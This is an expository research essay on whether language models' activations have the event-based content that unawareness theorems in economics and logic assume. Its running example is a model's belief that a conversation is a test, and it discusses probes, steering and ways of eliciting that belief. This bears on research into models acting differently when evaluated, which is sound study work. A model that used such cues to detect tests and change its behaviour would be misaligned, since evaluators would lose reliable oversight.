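# Do neural networks' internal states have the event-based content that unawareness theorems assume?

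## What the event-based assumption says and what it would require of a network

Economists, logicians and computer scientists usually model an agent's beliefs using possible states. A state is a complete description of one way things might be. The agent has ruled out some states and kept others, and it believes a claim when the claim is true in every state it has kept. Much of game theory relies on this model, which handles uncertainty well. For example, an agent unsure whether it will rain has kept some rainy states and some dry ones.

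Unawareness is harder to model. An agent is unaware of a possibility when it does not consider it at all, as opposed to considering it and being unsure. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) give the example of a man who signs a contract for a new house and never thinks of the city regulations that forbid the driveway he has planned. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know. They proved that, given a few axioms, an agent in a standard state-space model who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything. The proof assumes that whether an agent believes a claim depends only on the states in which the claim is true, so the wording of the claim makes no difference.

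The assumption matters for neural networks because researchers now attribute beliefs to language models, the networks behind chatbots, including beliefs about whether a conversation is a test. Anyone formally modeling a network that is unaware of a test has to accept or drop the assumption, and whether it holds for a trained network is partly an empirical question. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that language models' degrees of belief attach to phrasings rather than propositions. If so, the assumption fails. Smolin and Wilder (2026), however, find in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that for the most capable models, a single number per case predicts the responses to sixteen different prompts fairly well. Interpreting such findings requires an exact statement of the assumption.

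### States, events and belief operators

Suppose that only two things about a conversation matter: whether it is a test or ordinary use (deployment), and whether the prompt reads like a benchmark question or like casual chat. Crossing them gives four states:

- TB: a test with a benchmark-style prompt
- TC: a test with a casual prompt
- DB: deployment with a benchmark-style prompt
- DC: deployment with a casual prompt

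An event is a set of states, and a sentence expresses the event made up of the states where it is true. "This is a test" expresses {TB, TC}, and "the prompt is benchmark-style" expresses {TB, DB}. The four states yield sixteen events, including the empty set, which every contradiction expresses, and the full set Ω, which every tautology expresses.

A belief operator is a function that takes an event and returns the states in which the agent believes it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini write this operator as K and describe it as knowledge. Unlike belief, knowledge ordinarily has to be true. But Elliott (2018) points out in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* that their 1998 result does not assume that whatever the agent "knows" is true, so K can also stand for belief.

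A common way to build K starts from possibility sets. Let P(ω) be the set of states that the agent considers possible when ω is the true state. Then K(E) contains ω exactly when P(ω) lies wholly inside E. Imagine a network that treats every benchmark-style prompt as a test and draws no conclusion from a casual one. Its only input is the prompt, so P has to be the same in TB as in DB, and the same in TC as in DC:

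P(TB) = P(DB) = {TB}

P(TC) = P(DC) = {TC, DC}

The sentence "This is a test" expresses the event {TB, TC}. The network's possibility set lies inside that event in TB and DB, so K({TB, TC}) = {TB, DB}. The belief is false in DB, where an ordinary user has typed something that looks like an exam question. In TC and DC, where the prompt is casual, the network believes neither that this is a test nor that it is deployment. The network is uncertain rather than unaware, because it believes that it lacks the belief that this is a test. The event that it lacks this belief is {TC, DC}, and K({TC, DC}) = {TC, DC}.

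Dekel and colleagues use a Sherlock Holmes story to illustrate an agent who fails at this last step. A human intruder would have made the dog bark, and a canine intruder would have made the cat howl. Holmes infers from the silence that nobody came. Watson infers nothing and still considers all three states possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, because in one of the states he considers possible, he would have heard the bark and known. Cases like Watson's led many economists to hope that possibility sets could model unawareness, but the 1998 theorem rules this out under its assumptions.

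### Event sufficiency and real states

K takes events, whereas people and networks deal in sentences. To connect the two, Dekel and colleagues introduce a set of sentences and a function T that returns, for each sentence, the states in which it is true. For every sentence s there are further sentences: "not s", "the agent knows s" (written ks) and "the agent is unaware of s" (written us). Event sufficiency is then the following condition:

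If T(s) = T(s′), then T(ks) = T(ks′) and T(us) = T(us′).

Under the event-based assumption, if two sentences are true in exactly the same states, the agent believes one wherever it believes the other, and is unaware of one wherever it is unaware of the other. Logicians call the part about belief closure under logical equivalence.

The companion assumption, real states, says that in every state each sentence is either true or false and never both, so T(not s) is whatever remains of Ω after removing T(s). Simple tautologies such as "s implies s" are true in every state. A model is standard, in the 1998 paper's sense, when it has both properties. The modeller can then work with events instead of sentences and define K(E) as T(ks) for any s that expresses E, because event sufficiency guarantees that the choice of s makes no difference. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models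 of Unawareness*, start with events. Their model consists of a set of states and two functions on events, one for knowledge and one for awareness, and they add a language only later.

Philosophers call an attitude hyperintensional when it can apply to one sentence but not to another that is true in exactly the same possibilities. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes event sufficiency as the denial that knowledge or awareness of sentences is hyperintensional.

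Which sentences count as equivalent depends on which states the modeller includes. In the four-state example, "this is a test" and "this is not deployment" express the same event. If the modeller adds a fifth state in which the conversation is part of training, the two sentences express different events. An experimenter who finds that a network treats them differently has therefore found either a failure of event sufficiency or a possibility missing from the model. Elliott raises a related difficulty about which states there are. If they are all the metaphysically possible ones, then "water is H2O" has the same content as "H2O is H2O", and an agent who believes the second believes the first, even if the agent knows no chemistry. If the states are understood more epistemically, the two contents may differ.

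Dekel and colleagues concede that event sufficiency may seem the less intuitive of the two assumptions. But they find it quite natural once the states represent the agent's own view of what is possible, because if two sentences are equivalent in the agent's view, the agent should know both or neither. They would rather give up real states and allow subjective states in which a sentence the agent has never thought of is neither true nor false. This alternative is hard to check in a network, because researchers have no list of the possibilities that the network distinguishes and have to start with their own.

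### Two stronger demands

Critics of state-based models often rightly object that real agents do not see all the consequences of what they believe, but this objection mostly concerns conditions other than the event-based assumption. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, distinguish three of these conditions, which are listed in the table alongside the four-state example.

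| Condition | What it requires | How an agent would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under logical equivalence | Whoever believes s believes every sentence true in the same states | Believes "this is a test", does not believe "it is false that this is not a test" |
| Closure under logical implication | Whoever believes s believes everything that follows from s | Believes "this is a test with a casual prompt", does not believe "this is a test" |
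| Knowledge of valid formulas | The agent believes every tautology | Does not believe "either this is a test or it is not" |

Closure under implication implies closure under equivalence, since equivalent sentences follow from each other. It also implies that any agent with at least one belief believes every tautology, because a tautology follows from anything. Closure under equivalence implies neither closure under implication nor belief in tautologies. Fagin and colleagues show this with Montague-Scott structures, which replace possibility sets with a list, for each state, of the events the agent knows. Suppose the list in every state contains only the event {TB}. The agent then believes "this is a test with a benchmark-style prompt", but does not believe "this is a test" or any tautology. It must still believe "it is false that this is deployment or that the prompt is casual", because that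 sentence also expresses {TB}. Closure under equivalence is the only form of logical omniscience that these structures cannot avoid. To avoid it too, Fagin and colleagues list sentences instead of events, which lets them describe a student who knows that x + a = b but has not concluded that x = b − a.

Models built from possibility sets satisfy all three conditions, which may be why discussions treat them as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes the full form of the problem of logical omniscience, in which an agent knows every theorem and every consequence of what it knows. A network that fails to follow a long chain of inference is not omniscient in this sense, but it may still satisfy event sufficiency.

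Event sufficiency amounts to the strong condition, closure under implication, if we add the seemingly harmless assumption that agents who believe a conjunction also believe each part of it, however. Suppose that s′ follows from s. Then s and "s and s′" are true in the same states, so by event sufficiency an agent who believes s also believes "s and s′", and therefore believes s′. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, keep the assumption about conjunctions, since nobody can know that Jones and Smith are both late without knowing that Jones is late. They reject closure under implication, so they have to give up event sufficiency. On their account, the content of a sentence has two components, the states where it is true and the topic it is about. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, also drop both closure under equivalence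 and closure under entailment for what an agent intends.

Holliday keeps event sufficiency for awareness but gives up the habit of treating an event as a conjunction. He argues that the same set of states is the intersection of many different pairs of sets, and that someone can be aware of it without being aware of every set in those pairs. An experiment on networks therefore needs two sentences that are true in exactly the same states to test event sufficiency. A model that accepts "A and B" and then rejects "A" violates closure under implication, which is a different condition.

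### Activations, probes and steering

A language model receives text split into short pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network has a list of numbers for each token, and the list is often several thousand numbers long. These numbers, called activations, depend on the text so far, and all of the network's later output depends on them.

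A probe is a simple tool for reading a property from a network's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the network on sentences labelled true or false and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum tends to be high for true sentences and low for false ones. These weights define a direction in the space of activations. The probe's score for a new sentence is the same weighted sum, computed from that sentence's activations.

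Researchers often grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative case. If three true sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the true sentence scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Smolin and Wilder use the concordance index, which extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values.

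AUROC measures only ranking, which is an important limitation when testing for event sufficiency. Suppose a probe gives true sentences 0.9 and false ones 0.6 in one wording, but 0.4 and 0.1 in an equivalent wording. The AUROC within each wording is a perfect 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, though, the probe classifies every sentence in the first wording as true and every sentence in the second as false. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC on each wording separately and still completely fail to treat equivalent sentences alike.

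A good probe establishes that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Steering can test whether it does. The researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations during a run and checks whether the output changes. If adding the "true" direction makes the model affirm sentences it would otherwise deny, the direction has some causal influence on its answers.

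Evaluation awareness means that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use in its activations, words or behaviour. "Awareness" has a different meaning in the 1998 paper. Elliott distinguishes being aware *that* something is the case, which means knowing it, from being aware *of* a possibility, which requires only the capacity to entertain it. If a network considers whether a conversation is a test and wrongly concludes that it is not, it is aware of the possibility but not aware that it is in a test. Unawareness in the economists' sense would require that the distinction between test and deployment play no part in the network's processing, or at least that the network be unable to draw it.

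### The assumption as a test on a network

Call whatever a researcher takes to show what a model believes a readout. It may be a probe score, a stated answer or a choice. Write r(s, c) for the readout for sentence s in context c, where the context is everything in the model's input apart from the sentence itself. Event sufficiency for belief becomes:

If s and s′ are true in the same states, then r(s, c) = r(s′, c) for every context c.

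Each state specifies, among other things, which context the network has received. We count "the agent believes s" as true in a state when the readout for s is positive in that state's context. Event sufficiency requires "the agent believes s" and "the agent believes s′" to be true in the same states, so the two readouts must agree in every context. A parallel condition holds for awareness, with a readout for whether the model is aware of the possibility.

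Some readouts meet the condition by construction. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) define a component as knowing a fact when the fact is true in every overall state of the system in which the component has its current internal state. On this definition, any machine that knows one sentence also knows every equivalent sentence. A designer can use the definition to reason about the system, but the machine cannot use it to answer questions. Similarly, a researcher might train one probe for "this is a test" and use its score for every sentence that expresses the same event. Those sentences then agree because the researcher gave them all the same score. The condition is an empirical claim about the network only where the network handles s and s′ separately.

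Requiring exact equality is too strict because measurements are noisy, and a model that samples its answers may answer the same question differently each time. Smolin and Wilder account for this by treating each response as a noisy sign of one hidden degree of belief between 0 and 1. In each of three domains, including a decision about whether to test a patient for kidney disease, they gave each model sixteen prompts on each of 500 cases, then predicted held-out responses from the rest. For highly capable models, the concordance indices were between 0.8 and 0.95. In weaker models, different framings sometimes reflected the same hidden quantity on inconsistent numerical scales, much like the shifted probe scores above. The prompts vary the task about one unknown, not the logical form of a sentence, so the result bears only indirectly on event sufficiency. The method still applies, however,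 if disagreement between s and s′ is counted when it exceeds the disagreement between repeated readings of s.

Sentences about testing raise a further problem, because getting a readout for a sentence usually means putting it in the input, and its wording may be evidence that the model is being tested. A user who asks "is it false that this conversation is not an evaluation?" sounds more like an experimenter than one who asks "is this a test?". If the model's answer to the stilted question shows more suspicion, the model may have responded sensibly to that evidence. An experimenter can check for this by putting an equally stilted question about another topic in the context and then asking the plain question.

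Under the test condition, equivalent sentences may produce different activations as long as the readout agrees. Sentences with different tokens will produce different activations somewhere in the network, so a probe that can tell "this is a test" from "this is not deployment" by their wording does not show a violation. As Elliott explains, defenders of event-based content can allow that an agent represents one proposition in two ways, or under two modes of presentation, but they deny that the difference affects what the agent believes. The condition applies to each readout separately, so a network might satisfy it in its probe scores and violate it in its stated answers.

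Event sufficiency only compares sentences within the same context, so a readout may also change with the context, provided that the context changes the agent's evidence. Belief may vary from state to state, as when Watson believes one thing if the dog barks and another if it does not. Similarly, the network in the four-state example believes that it is in a test after a benchmark-style prompt but suspends judgement after a casual one. Smolin and Wilder observe a shift of this kind when they let a model reason for a while and then elicit its beliefs several times from that point on. The beliefs change appreciably during the reasoning. They take this as a reason to sometimes distinguish the beliefs of an instance (the base model together with a particular text in its context) from those of the base model.

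This latitude has a drawback: the modeller must include in the states any difference in context that changed the readout. Suppose two contexts belong to the same state because the model leaves out what distinguishes them (a line break, say), but the readout for s is positive in one and negative in the other. Then "the agent believes s" would be both true and false in a single state, and the assumption of real states fails. The modeller can always fix this by splitting the state in two. But after enough splits, the states describe quirks of formatting as much as ways the world might be, and the belief operator no longer carries much information about evidence.

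Finally, the assumption covers every kind of equivalent pair. The least demanding are paraphrases, such as "this is a test" and "this is an evaluation". Others are logical equivalents, such as a sentence and its double negation, or "if this is a test, the prompt is casual" and "if the prompt is not casual, this is not a test". The most demanding are pairs of necessarily true sentences. Hawke and colleagues use "2+2=4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular", which are about different things but are both true in every world. Event sufficiency requires a network that believes one of these to believe the other, along with every theorem of mathematics, though it doesn't require the network to believe either. A model that answers consistently across paraphrases has therefore met only a small part of the condition.

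Few people would expect any finite agent to pass the hardest tests, but defenders of the assumption have a reply. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, Holliday illustrates it with a sentence from game theory, "every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium." The sentence is true in every state, so it expresses Ω, the set of all states, and in standard models every agent knows Ω. But an agent may not know *that the sentence is true*, because it may not know which event the sentence expresses. Holliday proposes a corresponding principle for awareness: an agent is aware of an event if and only if it is aware of some sentence that it understands and that expresses the event. One negative readout would then prove little, since another wording might succeed. An experimenter could test wordings one by one and establish awareness at the first success, but if the list of wordings is endless,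 no run of failures would establish unawareness.

If researchers could use the reply without limit, no evidence could count against event sufficiency, because they could blame every mismatch between equivalent sentences on a misunderstood sentence. The reply is convincing when there is separate evidence of misunderstanding, such as a model also misusing "correlated equilibrium" in other questions. It is much less convincing for a pair like "this is a test" and "it is false that this is not a test" when the model handles negation correctly elsewhere.

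## The triviality theorem and the step that uses logical equivalence

The 1998 theorem uses event sufficiency at only one important step, where the proof replaces the sentence "I do not know that I am unaware of this" with a tautology because both are true in every state. A network could treat these two sentences as equivalent while handling paraphrases and double negations inconsistently, or the reverse.

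### Three axioms and a short proof

For an event E, let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. Write ¬ for the complement, so that ¬K(E) is the set of states in which the agent does not know E. Dekel and colleagues do not define U in terms of K. They allow any function that satisfies three axioms:

- **Plausibility**: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
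- **KU introspection**: KU(E) = ∅. In no state does the agent know that it is unaware of E.
- **AU introspection**: U(E) ⊆ UU(E). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Plausibility depends on taking unawareness to mean a failure to foresee something. A doctor fifty years before the paper was unaware of AIDS in the sense that the possibility of such a disease never occurred to her. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. The other two axioms extend the same idea to unawareness itself. An agent may well know that there is *something* it is unaware of, but it can hardly know which event that is without becoming aware of it.

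The proof takes four lines:

1. U(E) ⊆ UU(E), by AU introspection.
2. UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E), by the second half of plausibility, applied to the event U(E) instead of E.
3. ¬KU(E) = Ω, because KU introspection makes KU(E) empty.
4. Therefore U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).

So wherever the agent is unaware of anything, it fails to know Ω, the event that is true in every state.

This conclusion does not hold for Watson, from the Sherlock Holmes story, because he violates AU introspection. Suppose we call him unaware of an event when he does not know it, does not know that he does not know it, and so on. He is then unaware of a human intruder only in the state where nobody came. He never knows that nobody came, but he always knows that he does not know it, so he counts as aware of the event that nobody came. That is the same event as his being unaware of a human intruder. Dekel and colleagues find it unreasonable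 that he should be aware of exactly which event he is unaware of.

### From ignorance of Ω to triviality

Failing to know Ω is odd, but it is not yet a contradiction. The theorems come from adding one of three conditions.

| Added condition | In words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation: K(Ω) = Ω | The agent always knows what is true in every state | U(E) = ∅: the agent is never unaware of anything |
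| Monotonicity: if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F) | The agent knows whatever follows from something it knows | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F): an agent unaware of anything knows nothing |
| Weak necessitation: ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω) | An agent aware of any event knows what is true in every state | U(E) = U(F) ⊆ ¬K(G): an agent unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing |

By line 4, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). Under necessitation, ¬K(Ω) is empty, so U(E) is empty too. Under monotonicity, an agent that knows any event F also knows Ω, because F is a subset of Ω. An agent that is unaware of E does not know Ω, so it knows no event. Under weak necessitation, an agent that does not know Ω is unaware of every event F, so U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω) ⊆ U(F). Exchanging E and F shows that U(E) = U(F). An agent that is unaware of one event is therefore unaware of every event and, by the first half of plausibility, knows none of them.

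Models built from possibility sets satisfy both necessitation and monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues describe a three-state model that gives up both and allows partial unawareness while satisfying all three axioms. In state c, the agent is unaware of {c} and of {a, b}, but it knows {a, c}. However, in c the agent is also aware of Ω and does not know it. Weak necessitation excludes such agents, which seems reasonable because anyone who is aware of rain should know that if it is raining, it is raining.

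In *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2024) tries to keep possibility sets by changing the definition of knowledge. Under the usual definition, an agent that considers no state possible knows every event, because the empty set is a subset of every event. Rathke stipulates that such an agent knows nothing. This removes the contradiction with necessitation, but in these states the agent is unaware of every event, which is the all-or-nothing unawareness that the 1998 theorem permits. Rathke's model also allows unawareness of only some events, in states like Watson's, but AU introspection fails there.

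### The substitution

The proof manipulates events, which hides the use of event sufficiency in line 3. It shows up when we write the argument with sentences. Let s be "this is a test", and suppose that the agent is unaware of that possibility. By AU introspection and plausibility, it does not know the following sentence:

¬kus: "The agent does not know that it is unaware of the possibility that this is a test."

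By KU introspection, this sentence is true in every state. By the real-states assumption, so is "if it is raining, it is raining." The two sentences therefore express the same event, and event sufficiency requires the agent to know both or neither. The agent does not know the first, so it does not know the second. By weak necessitation, an agent that does not know "if it is raining, it is raining" must be unaware of rain. An agent unaware of tests is therefore unaware of rain and, by the same argument, of everything else.

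The change of subject from tests to rain matters. If event sufficiency let us replace ¬kus only with "if this is a test, this is a test", the agent would fail to know a tautology about tests. Weak necessitation permits this when the agent is unaware of tests, and Dekel and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether such an agent knows that tautology. The narrower substitution leads to a contradiction only under full necessitation, which requires the agent to know every tautology.

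So the theorem requires knowledge to be closed under logical equivalence only for pairs consisting of a sentence like ¬kus and a tautology about something else, which is much weaker than closure in general. The proof doesn't depend on whether an agent who is aware of one sentence is also aware of its equivalents.

¬kus is true in every state only because the modeller has imposed KU introspection everywhere. Propositional logic does not make it a tautology, so a network might treat all propositionally equivalent sentences alike and still distinguish ¬kus from "if it is raining, it is raining". Evidence from paraphrases, negations and conditionals therefore cannot establish that substituting one for the other is legitimate for that network.

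### Testing the pair on a network

A direct test would compare a model's readouts for the two sentences while the model is unaware of s. Asking the model whether it knows that it is unaware of being tested may remove that unawareness, because the question mentions testing.

Referring to the possibility indirectly does not help. Elliott imagines an agent, Iggy, who gives the name "Silly" to whichever proposition has the shortest English expression among those he is unaware of. Iggy can be confident that he is unaware of Silly, provided the name refers to anything. But he does not know which proposition Silly is, so there is still no particular proposition that he knows he is unaware of. A prompt that referred to "a possibility you have not considered" would likewise test a sentence other than ¬kus.

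An agent's choices are not a much better measure of its beliefs. Elliott argues that believing a necessary truth should have few effects on behaviour, because the agent also believes that this truth will hold whatever the agent does. Whether the agent "believes" ¬kus might then make no difference to any of its decisions. The remaining option is to read the belief from the model's activations, which does not require asking the model the question. Researchers would need a probe for a belief about the absence of knowledge about unawareness, and some assurance that the probe measured more than the presence of words such as "unaware".

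A partial test is easier, because the two readouts must agree even when the model is fully aware that it might be tested. An experimenter could mention testing openly, then compare the model's answers about ¬kus with its answers about a tautology. A reliable mismatch would be evidence against event sufficiency for this pair, provided that the model understood the nested sentence and that KU introspection holds for the model. We would learn little from agreement about what happens when the model is unaware, which is the case that matters for the theorem.

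### Requiring the axioms only at some states

Fritz and Lederman keep both event sufficiency and the real-states assumption, but deny that the three axioms must hold at every state. They distinguish states that represent situations the model is meant to describe from states that only specify what the agent knows or is aware of. They call the first kind "real", but we will call them target states to avoid confusion with the real-states assumption.

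The distinction is already common in economics. An analyst modeling rational people who doubt each other's rationality has to include states in which those people are irrational, since otherwise the model could not represent the doubts. But the analyst is not predicting that anyone will be irrational. Similarly, the arguments for the three axioms concern what agents are actually like, so they support imposing the axioms only at target states.

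The axioms themselves give a reason to include a state that violates them. If the agent is unaware of E, then AU introspection and plausibility imply that it does not know ¬KU(E). To represent that an agent does not know a claim, a model usually includes a possible state in which the claim is false. In a state where ¬KU(E) is false, the agent knows that it is unaware of E, which violates KU introspection.

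Fritz and Lederman's model has three states, of which only α is a target state. The event E is {α, ω1}.

| State | States the agent considers possible | Unaware of E? | Knows that it is unaware of E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | α, ω1, ω2 | Yes | No |
| ω1 | ω1 | Yes | Yes |
| ω2 | ω2 | No | No |

In α and ω1, the agent is unaware of any event that contains ω1 but not ω2. In every other case it is aware of the event. So U(E) = {α, ω1}, which is E itself. The agent knows this event only in ω1, so ¬KU(E) = {α, ω2}. In the original proof this set had to be Ω, but here it is smaller, so the substitution fails. All three axioms hold at α, where the agent knows Ω, is aware of some events and is unaware of E.

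This kind of unawareness is easy to obtain. Fritz and Lederman start with any model of knowledge in which the agent does not know a contradiction at α. They prove that the model can be extended so that the agent is unaware of E at α, with all three axioms holding there, if and only if two conditions are met. First, at α, the agent neither knows E nor knows that it does not know E. Second, the same is true of at least one event that obtains at α.

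The reply succeeds against the 1998 theorem as stated. ω1 is a strange state, because in it the agent knows E while being unaware of E. But the model does not predict that any agent will be in such a state, so no one has to explain how an agent could be. Dekel and colleagues cannot consistently object to the strangeness, because their own alternative includes states where "it is raining or it is not raining" is not true.

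The reply creates a problem for research on networks. At α, both ¬KU(E) and Ω obtain, but the agent knows only Ω. An experimenter who considered only target states would record a violation of event sufficiency. In the model there is no violation, because the two events differ at ω2's neighbour ω1, a state that no experiment could produce. If modellers may add such states freely, they can explain away almost any mismatch between sentences that seem equivalent.

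### A second triviality result

Fritz and Lederman go on to prove a triviality theorem that their own distinction cannot avoid, since it requires its axioms at only a single state. Write A(E) for the set of states in which the agent is aware of E. The theorem uses two principles:

- An agent aware of the negation of a claim is aware of the claim.
- An agent aware of a conjunction is aware of each conjunct.

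Suppose the agent is aware of some event E. Since E is the same event as E ∩ Ω, the agent is aware of a conjunction that has Ω as a conjunct, and is therefore aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of ∅, so the agent is also aware of ∅. For any event F, ∅ is the same event as ∅ ∩ F, so the agent is aware of F.

This proof requires event sufficiency for awareness, whereas the 1998 proof uses event sufficiency for knowledge. The equivalences in this proof are also much more ordinary. In the last step, for example, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" count as the same event.

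Like Holliday, Fritz and Lederman reject the principle about conjunctions, at least for two kinds of awareness: attending to something, and having the concepts needed to think of it. The four-state example from earlier shows how the principle can fail. Imagine a network that distinguishes benchmark-style prompts from casual ones but does not distinguish tests from deployment. We can represent its awareness by dividing the states into two cells, {TB, DB} and {TC, DC}. The network is aware of an event only if the event does not split a cell. It is therefore aware of "the prompt is benchmark-style", which expresses {TB, DB}, and unaware of "this is a test", which expresses {TB, TC}. But {TB, DB} is also the intersection of these two events:

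- {TB, DB, TC}: the prompt is benchmark-style or this is a test.
- {TB, DB, DC}: the prompt is benchmark-style or this is deployment.

Each conjunct splits a cell, so the network is unaware of both, but it is aware of an event that can be described as their conjunction. Fritz and Lederman develop this into a general class of models, in which each state has its own division into cells, and prove that the logic of this class is complete and decidable.

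This defence works only for someone who already accepts event-based content. Others will take the principle about conjunctions to be obvious and conclude that awareness must be hyperintensional. Fritz and Lederman allow that the principle may be right for a third kind of awareness, the ability to process a sentence, and some natural readouts of networks test for this ability. Suppose a researcher counts a network as aware of a claim when it can process a sentence expressing that claim. Suppose the researcher also finds that any network that can process "A and B" can process "A" and "B", and that a network can process a sentence if and only if it can process its negation. Both principles would then hold of the readout, and any model with event sufficiency would have to represent the network as aware of everything or nothing.

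### False beliefs about one's own awareness

Elliott keeps closure under equivalence at every state and questions the axioms instead. For each state, his possible-worlds awareness models list the events the agent believes and the events it is aware of, meaning those it can entertain. The agent is aware of everything it believes. If it is aware of some events, it is also aware of their negations and conjunctions, and if it is aware of Ω, it believes Ω. The models impose no other constraints, so the agent's beliefs may be false or inconsistent.

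Elliott argues that KU introspection is wrong if K stands for belief. He supposes that philosophers have persuaded Iggy that nobody is ever aware of propositions or believes them, because such talk belongs to a mistaken theory of the mind. Iggy has thought a great deal about his own attitude to that theory, so he is certainly aware of the proposition that he does not believe the theory. But he falsely believes that he is unaware of that proposition.

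To show that giving up KU introspection is enough, Elliott offers a model with three states, ω1 to ω3. The version in his 2018 manuscript does not work. The agent does not believe in any of the states that it is unaware of something, so KU introspection still holds. Necessitation also holds, so the 1998 theorem applies. The model instead violates plausibility. In ω1 the agent is unaware of {ω2}, an event it does not believe in any state. "The agent does not believe {ω2}" is therefore true in every state, so it expresses Ω, which the agent believes. The proof omits the case of events that the agent never believes.

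A different model with three states does support Elliott's main point:

| State | Events the agent is aware of | Events the agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| x | ∅, {z}, {x, y}, Ω | Ω |
| y | All | Every event that contains x |
| z | All | Every event that contains y |

In x the agent is unaware of {x}, {y}, {x, z} and {y, z}, and in the other states it is aware of everything. So U(E) is {x} for each of these four events, and AU introspection holds because the agent in x is unaware of {x}. Plausibility also holds. In x the agent believes only Ω, and "the agent does not believe E" is never Ω, because the agent believes each of the four events in either y or z. KU introspection fails in y. There the agent is aware of everything but wrongly thinks it is in x, so it believes that it is unaware of {x}. The model fails some stronger principles that Elliott also wanted to establish, but it is enough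 to answer the 1998 theorem.

This reply is the most relevant to language models, whose readouts can be false. If stated answers are the readout, a model that reasons about whether it is being tested and immediately afterwards says it has never considered the question would violate KU introspection in the same way as Iggy. Researchers could look for such cases, and if they found any, ¬kus would be false in some of the states, so the modeller could no longer treat it as equivalent to a tautology.

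The reply is not available if K has to be knowledge, because KU introspection then follows from the other two axioms. Suppose an agent knows that it is unaware of E. Since knowledge is always true, the agent is unaware of E, and by AU introspection it is unaware of being unaware of E. But then, by plausibility, it does not know that it is unaware of E, which contradicts the supposition.

For knowledge, Elliott therefore rejects the second half of plausibility. On a coarse-grained view, some sentences of the form "I do not know E" express Ω, and an agent can know Ω by knowing any simple tautology. The agent can then know what such a sentence expresses without having the concepts to think of E. The second half is appealing because this seems impossible. Elliott concludes that the theorem presents no new problem for event-based content. He thinks knowing ¬KU(E) while unaware of E is no stranger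 than knowing "p or not p" while unaware of p, which defenders of event-based content accepted long ago.

That is a fair response for someone who has independent reasons to accept event-based content. The question here, though, is whether a trained network's states have such content. Elliott's argument shows that the theorem does not refute the assumption, but it gives no reason to expect a network to satisfy it.

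Whether AU introspection is plausible depends on what the states are. Elliott imagines an alien who says, in its own language, that Iggy is not aware that skirnobs (a fruit from its planet) are poisonous. Iggy can think of this as "what the alien just said". If states are metaphysically possible worlds, he may then be aware of his own unawareness without being aware that skirnobs are poisonous, contrary to AU introspection. But he could probably also think of skirnobs as the fruit found at a certain distance and direction from Earth, and awareness would then be so easy to have that hardly anyone would be unaware of anything. If states are instead ways the world might be for all one can tell by reasoning alone, these descriptions pick out different events, and AU introspection looks defensible.

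### States that leave sentences unsettled

Dekel and colleagues prefer to give up the real-states assumption, and they illustrate this option with an example. It has one real state, a, and one subjective state, b, which is how things look to the agent. In a, the agent considers only b possible. Each sentence now has two sets, the states where it is true and the states where it is false, and b may be in neither. The agent is unaware of exactly those sentences that are neither true nor false at b.

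Suppose b leaves "this is a test" unsettled. The sentence ¬kus is then true at a and unsettled at b, but a tautology about something the agent is aware of is true at both. The two sentences no longer have the same content, so the substitution fails. The agent knows the tautology, does not know ¬kus, and is unaware of some things but not others. The three axioms hold in a natural sense, as do counterparts of necessitation and monotonicity.

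An outside observer would still see the mismatch, as with Fritz and Lederman's model. At the only real state, ¬kus and the tautology are both true, but the agent knows only one of them. Event sufficiency holds only for contents that include what is true at b.

Holliday proves that unsettled states are not enough by themselves to allow unawareness. His version of the theorem does not mention states. It applies to any collection of events ordered by entailment, provided that one event, the least, entails all the others and that negating it twice gives it back. If KU(E) is always the least event, the second half of plausibility, AU introspection and necessitation together rule out unawareness again. The example in the 1998 paper escapes this result because "the agent knows that it is unaware of s" is never true there but is unsettled at b, so it is not false everywhere.

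Holliday makes a similar point about Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's 2006 model, the one economists most often use in applications. Its states also describe the world only partly. But he argues that what they call events are really pairs, each made up of a set of states and something like a subject matter. A contradiction about sheep would then differ in content from one about black holes. If he is right, the model resembles the two-component account of Hawke and colleagues, and does not show that unawareness is compatible with purely event-based content.

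Holliday's alternative keeps such content and is built from partial possibilities, ordered by how specific they are. His version of the Watson story has three: m, which leaves open whether the dog barks, and its refinements b (the dog barks) and n (it does not). An agent is aware of an event if, for every possibility it is aware of, it is also aware of the least specific refinements in which the event holds and the least specific in which it does not. In n, Watson is aware only of m, not of its refinements b and n, so he is unaware of the event that the dog barks. He is also unaware of his unawareness.

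The substitution is legitimate in this model. Watson can never know that he is unaware of the barking, so "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" expresses Ω, and Watson knows Ω. Holliday accepts this consequence and weakens plausibility so that its second half applies only when "the agent does not know E" expresses an event other than Ω. With that change, all the other axioms of the necessitation version of the theorem are consistent with partial unawareness.

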